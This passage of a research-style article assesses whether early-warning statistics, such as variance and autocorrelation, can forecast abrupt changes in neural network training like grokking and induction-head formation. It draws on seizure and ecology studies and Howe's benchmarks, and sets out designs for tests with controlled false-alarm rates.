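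A test also needs to measure the false-alarm rate over whole runs, because an alarm with a 1% chance of going off falsely at each check has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent checks.

How many false alarms someone can accept depends on what they would do in response to an alarm. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, note that if an action has no drawbacks and could help, people should take it without waiting for a warning. Warnings matter when the action has serious drawbacks, because people then have to weigh the harm of acting needlessly against the harm of missing an event. An alarm that is right a third of the time might justify saving extra checkpoints, but probably not stopping a large training run.

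Du Plessis and colleagues also argue that nobody can measure the skill of a prediction that has no time limit. The prediction "this network will grok" can't be proven wrong, because the network could always grok later. Adding "within 5,000 steps" makes the prediction testable.

### Error rates under ideal conditions

Researchers with only one record can simulate the replicates they lack. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings fit two models to the record, an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with a constant restoring rate and a system whose control parameter moves steadily towards a fold. They simulate 500 records from each model and calculate Kendall's $\tau$ for the variance in each record. The overlap between the two sets of values shows how often the statistic would confuse a stable system with a deteriorating one.

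They compared this with a more direct method, which measures how much better the deteriorating model fits a record than the stable one. The table gives the results for a simulated population, an experimental population of water fleas that researchers were driving towards a crash, and an Antarctic ice core that other researchers had cited as showing a warning:

| Record | Points | Collapses detected at a 5% false-alarm rate: variance | Same: model fit | False-alarm rate when detecting 90% of collapses: variance | Same: model fit |
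|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, the variance alarm went off about as often in stable systems as in deteriorating ones, so it gave almost no information. The conditions were favourable, because the simulated systems satisfied the assumptions behind the classical theory. Many stable simulations had strong upward trends by chance, including one whose autocorrelation had a $\tau$ of 0.7.

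The model fit did much better on the longest record, but it requires a good description of both alternatives. In network training, the stable alternative would have to include a falling loss, changing gradient noise and the learning-rate schedule. Training more networks in which the event does not happen is simpler and needs fewer assumptions.

### No slowing before 105 seizures

Scheffer and colleagues listed epileptic seizures among the abrupt changes that can follow rising variance. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, tested this on recordings that also contained long periods without seizures. Electrodes inside the skulls of 28 people with epilepsy recorded about 1,650 brain sites over 2,056 hours, which included 105 seizures.

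Wilkat and colleagues computed the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation in windows of about 20 seconds. At each site, they compared the values from the four hours before seizures with the values from the rest of the recording, leaving out the hour after each seizure began. Their measure was equivalent to the probability that a random value from before a seizure is higher than a random value from another time, so it did not depend on a threshold. Pre-seizure periods of two hours, one hour and half an hour gave similar results.

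The control repeated the analysis with 19 sets of false seizure times, made by shuffling the intervals between each person's seizures. A site passed only if the real times gave a larger difference than all 19 false sets. One site in 20, or about 82 in total, should pass by chance.

235 sites passed for autocorrelation and 190 for variance, but at most of them the statistics were lower before seizures. Only two or three people showed signs of slowing down, at 1 to 2% of their recorded sites. Both statistics also rose and fell strongly over about 24 hours, probably with sleep and waking. Looking only at the hours before seizures, someone could easily have mistaken part of this daily rhythm for a warning.

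A later study with much longer recordings, *Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility* (Maturana, Meisel and colleagues, 2020), had more encouraging results. It analysed 2,871 seizures in 14 people. Variance and autocorrelation followed cycles lasting hours to days, and seizures tended to happen while both were rising. Maturana and colleagues combined these cycles with the rate of abnormal electrical spikes to forecast periods of high risk, using only each person's earlier seizures. These periods took up about 9% of the time but contained 77% of seizures on average, compared with 9.6% for a random forecast.

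They argue that this does not contradict the earlier negative findings, because the signals change over longer periods than those studies examined. But in four people, most seizures came while the statistics were falling. The forecast succeeded by learning each person's pattern, so it does not show that rising statistics are a universal warning. A network usually groks only once, so a similar forecast for training would have to learn from other runs.

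Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) showed in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* that standard models of a honeybee colony slow down before collapse. They also found that early-warning statistics rose in records of hive temperature, but these rises barely distinguished colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature distinguished them slightly better. The equivalent comparison in training is between fluctuations in the loss and the loss itself, which is easier to record.

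### A benchmark of 466 grokking runs

Howe tested several warnings in neural networks under stricter rules. Each alarm could go off only once per run. Howe chose the thresholds on one set of runs, allowing false alarms in at most 5% of runs without the event, then tested them on other runs. Howe also pre-registered the main tests, publishing the predictions and success criteria before the new runs existed.

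The benchmark contained 466 existing runs of small transformers on modular arithmetic and simple networks on handwritten digits. Many came from experiments that deliberately changed the timing of grokking, in some cases by a factor of about 100. Howe's *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026) describes some of these changes, including an extra training signal that taught the network that $a+b$ and $b+a$ are equivalent. All 15 runs with this signal grokked, with a median speedup of 2.7 times over matching runs without it. In five runs that also controlled the size of the weights, the median speedup was 17 times.

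On the handwritten digits, the best alarm under ordinary conditions combined several measurements. It went off a median of 10,400 steps before generalization, or 60% of the wait, and gave no false alarms in runs where the network had learned the wrong structure. On new runs, the median lead was 18,000 steps.

Howe then set the alarms using ordinary runs and tested them on runs with the changed training recipes. An alarm based on the size of the weights had a median lead of zero, because the new recipes allowed networks to generalize at weight sizes where ordinary networks never did. The combined alarm also failed, because it had used weight size to avoid false alarms and the new recipes made weight size misleading. A simpler probe of the networks' internal representations still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was prone to false alarms on runs that resembled grokking runs.

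Howe avoided this conflict by adding a condition on weight size, taken from earlier work on the mechanism of grokking rather than fitted to the benchmark. The new alarm had a median lead of 12,400 steps under the changed recipes and missed no events. Thresholds fitted to handwritten digits did not work on modular arithmetic, and vice versa.

In modular arithmetic, no alarm stayed within the 5% limit on false alarms. Some networks that could not generalize had still learned much of the right structure, and they showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before grokking.

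The most relevant failure for generic statistics was a spectral probe that did not use labels (the correct answers). In validation, it had a lead of 34,200 steps, the longest in the benchmark. Howe then ran a pre-registered confirmation on fresh runs, and the probe gave warnings in runs that could not generalize. Within individual runs, it had mostly been detecting the changed training recipe, not the approach of grokking. Xu's commutator defect also rose in runs that never generalized, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test on the spectral heat capacity.

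### Forecasting induction heads

Public language models are of limited use for this kind of test. Howe examined checkpoints from five Pythia models. The previous-token head formed before the induction head, but all five models acquired induction after roughly 2.1 billion tokens. They had the same batch size and context length, and each configuration had only one run. Howe therefore trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language in which passages sometimes repeat.

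Thirty of the 45 runs differed only in their random seeds. Induction heads could not form in the other 15, because 10 trained on a version of the language without repetition and five had only one layer. Howe defined the event as the point where repetition lowered the loss by at least 2 nats at two checks in a row. All 30 ordinary runs reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

The alarm went off when the previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10. Alarm times and event times had a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would mean that the alarms came in exactly the same order as the events. The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the time to the event.

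Howe also tested an alarm based on the training loss, with the best threshold chosen in hindsight. Its rank correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in one case it came 25 steps late. The loss therefore indicated which runs would acquire the ability sooner, but only once the change was already under way.

The previous-token alarm did not go off in any of the 10 runs without repetition. This surprised Howe, who had expected the previous-token head to form anyway and cause false alarms. The language was so simple that the head had no other use.

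Howe next used the alarm to predict that the event would come 825 to 1,125 steps after it. The event fell within this range in all 15 runs held back for testing. Howe then applied the same rule, unchanged, to new settings. The prediction was right in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in nine of 10 with a different artificial language. None of the six control runs set off the alarm.

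### A language built to cause false alarms

In the most informative test, Howe tried to make the alarm fail. In a new "trap" language, each token depended partly on the one before it, so a previous-token head was useful even without repetition. Howe trained 10 networks on a form of this language that prevented induction from developing. The alarm went off in all 10, between steps 650 and 4,400.

A combined rule fixed this by requiring the previous-token score and an early improvement in copying behaviour to appear at the same check. It gave no false alarms in either language. In the trap language, it also had a rank correlation of 1.000 with the event across 10 runs and a median lead of 1,900 steps. The improvement in copying was unreliable alone because it briefly gave a false signal in two of the 10 runs that did acquire induction.

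The fixed forecast of 825 to 1,125 steps also failed when Howe changed the speed of training. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times longer, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times longer. At the lower learning rate, a gap of 975 steps would become about 2,200 steps, far outside the forecast.

Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event, with a median of 0.843. Howe therefore changed the rule to forecast the event between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step. The event fell within this interval in all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not used before. The new forecast is much less precise, though. For an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, which is nearly as wide as the range of event times among the 30 original runs. The new rule is therefore more useful for comparing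 different training settings than for predicting which of several runs with the same settings will change first.

Howe reports no false alarms for the correctly combined rule across 33 control runs. Even if all 33 were independent and equally difficult, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if 5% of runs had an event and the rule detected every one, fewer than 40% of its alarms would be correct.

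These results support warnings based on a known mechanism more than generic ones. The failure of the spectral probe shows that a long lead in validation is weak evidence. It does not show that variance or lag-1 autocorrelation would fail, because Howe did not report testing either of these classical statistics. The language models were small, and induction was the only ability tested. Its precursor was known because researchers had already worked out how induction heads develop. For most abilities that would worry a developer, nobody knows the precursor. Howe notes that developers of the largest models also train each one only once and have no matching runs in which the ability cannot form.

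### A fair test of variance and autocorrelation

A fair test would start with written definitions of the event and the alarm. The alarm's definition should include the recorded quantity, how often it is recorded, the window length, the method of removing trends, and the value that triggers the alarm. If these choices are left open, it is easy to find an apparent success by chance. Three window lengths, three methods of removing trends and four recorded quantities give 36 versions of an alarm. If each had an independent 5% chance of looking successful by luck, at least one would do so 84% of the time. The researcher should therefore choose one version on a first set of runs and keep it unchanged for the rest of the test.

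The runs without the event should have the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule and weight decay as the runs with it. Otherwise the statistic may detect only the difference in settings, as in several of the grokking studies. For grokking, good controls include operations on which networks never generalize and the symmetric data split of Tian and colleagues. For induction heads, the controls should include networks that learn Howe's trap language but cannot develop induction. Runs that stop too early should go in a separate group.

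The test also needs many such runs. Howe requires at least five on each side of every split, which prevents the worst errors but cannot establish a low false-alarm rate. A researcher would need 59 control runs with no alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

Reports of lead time should include the false-alarm rate and the share of events missed. Missed events matter because, as Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen stress, a transition may be approaching even when no signal is detectable. Each alarm should also predict an event within a stated number of steps. Comparing the alarms with simple baselines would show whether they improve prediction. These baselines could include the best threshold on the loss, an alarm that goes off when the network has memorized its training data, and a constant guess based on earlier runs. In Howe's 30 runs, guessing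 step 6,525 every time would have been off by at most 875 steps.

The researcher should then apply the frozen alarm to runs with a different learning rate, batch size, optimizer and model size. Variance and autocorrelation are especially likely to fail this test because, in the quadratic model, changing the learning rate, batch size or optimizer can change them even when curvature stays the same. Dividing by each run's early values would help if the new setting applies from the first step, but not if a schedule changes it during the run. Wang and colleagues' detector used a relative threshold of this kind but still failed in some cases when they changed the share of the addition table used for training.

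A statistic that passes all these tests would be a useful warning, but the tests would not show that critical slowing down explains why it works. To test that, a researcher could push copies of the network along the measured direction and time their recovery, in runs with and without an alarm. If critical slowing down is the explanation, recovery should be slower before real events than at the same stage of the control runs.

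Testing the alarms on small models would not need a large budget. Howe trained 118 small language models and lists the hardware as a single consumer graphics card, an RTX 3080.
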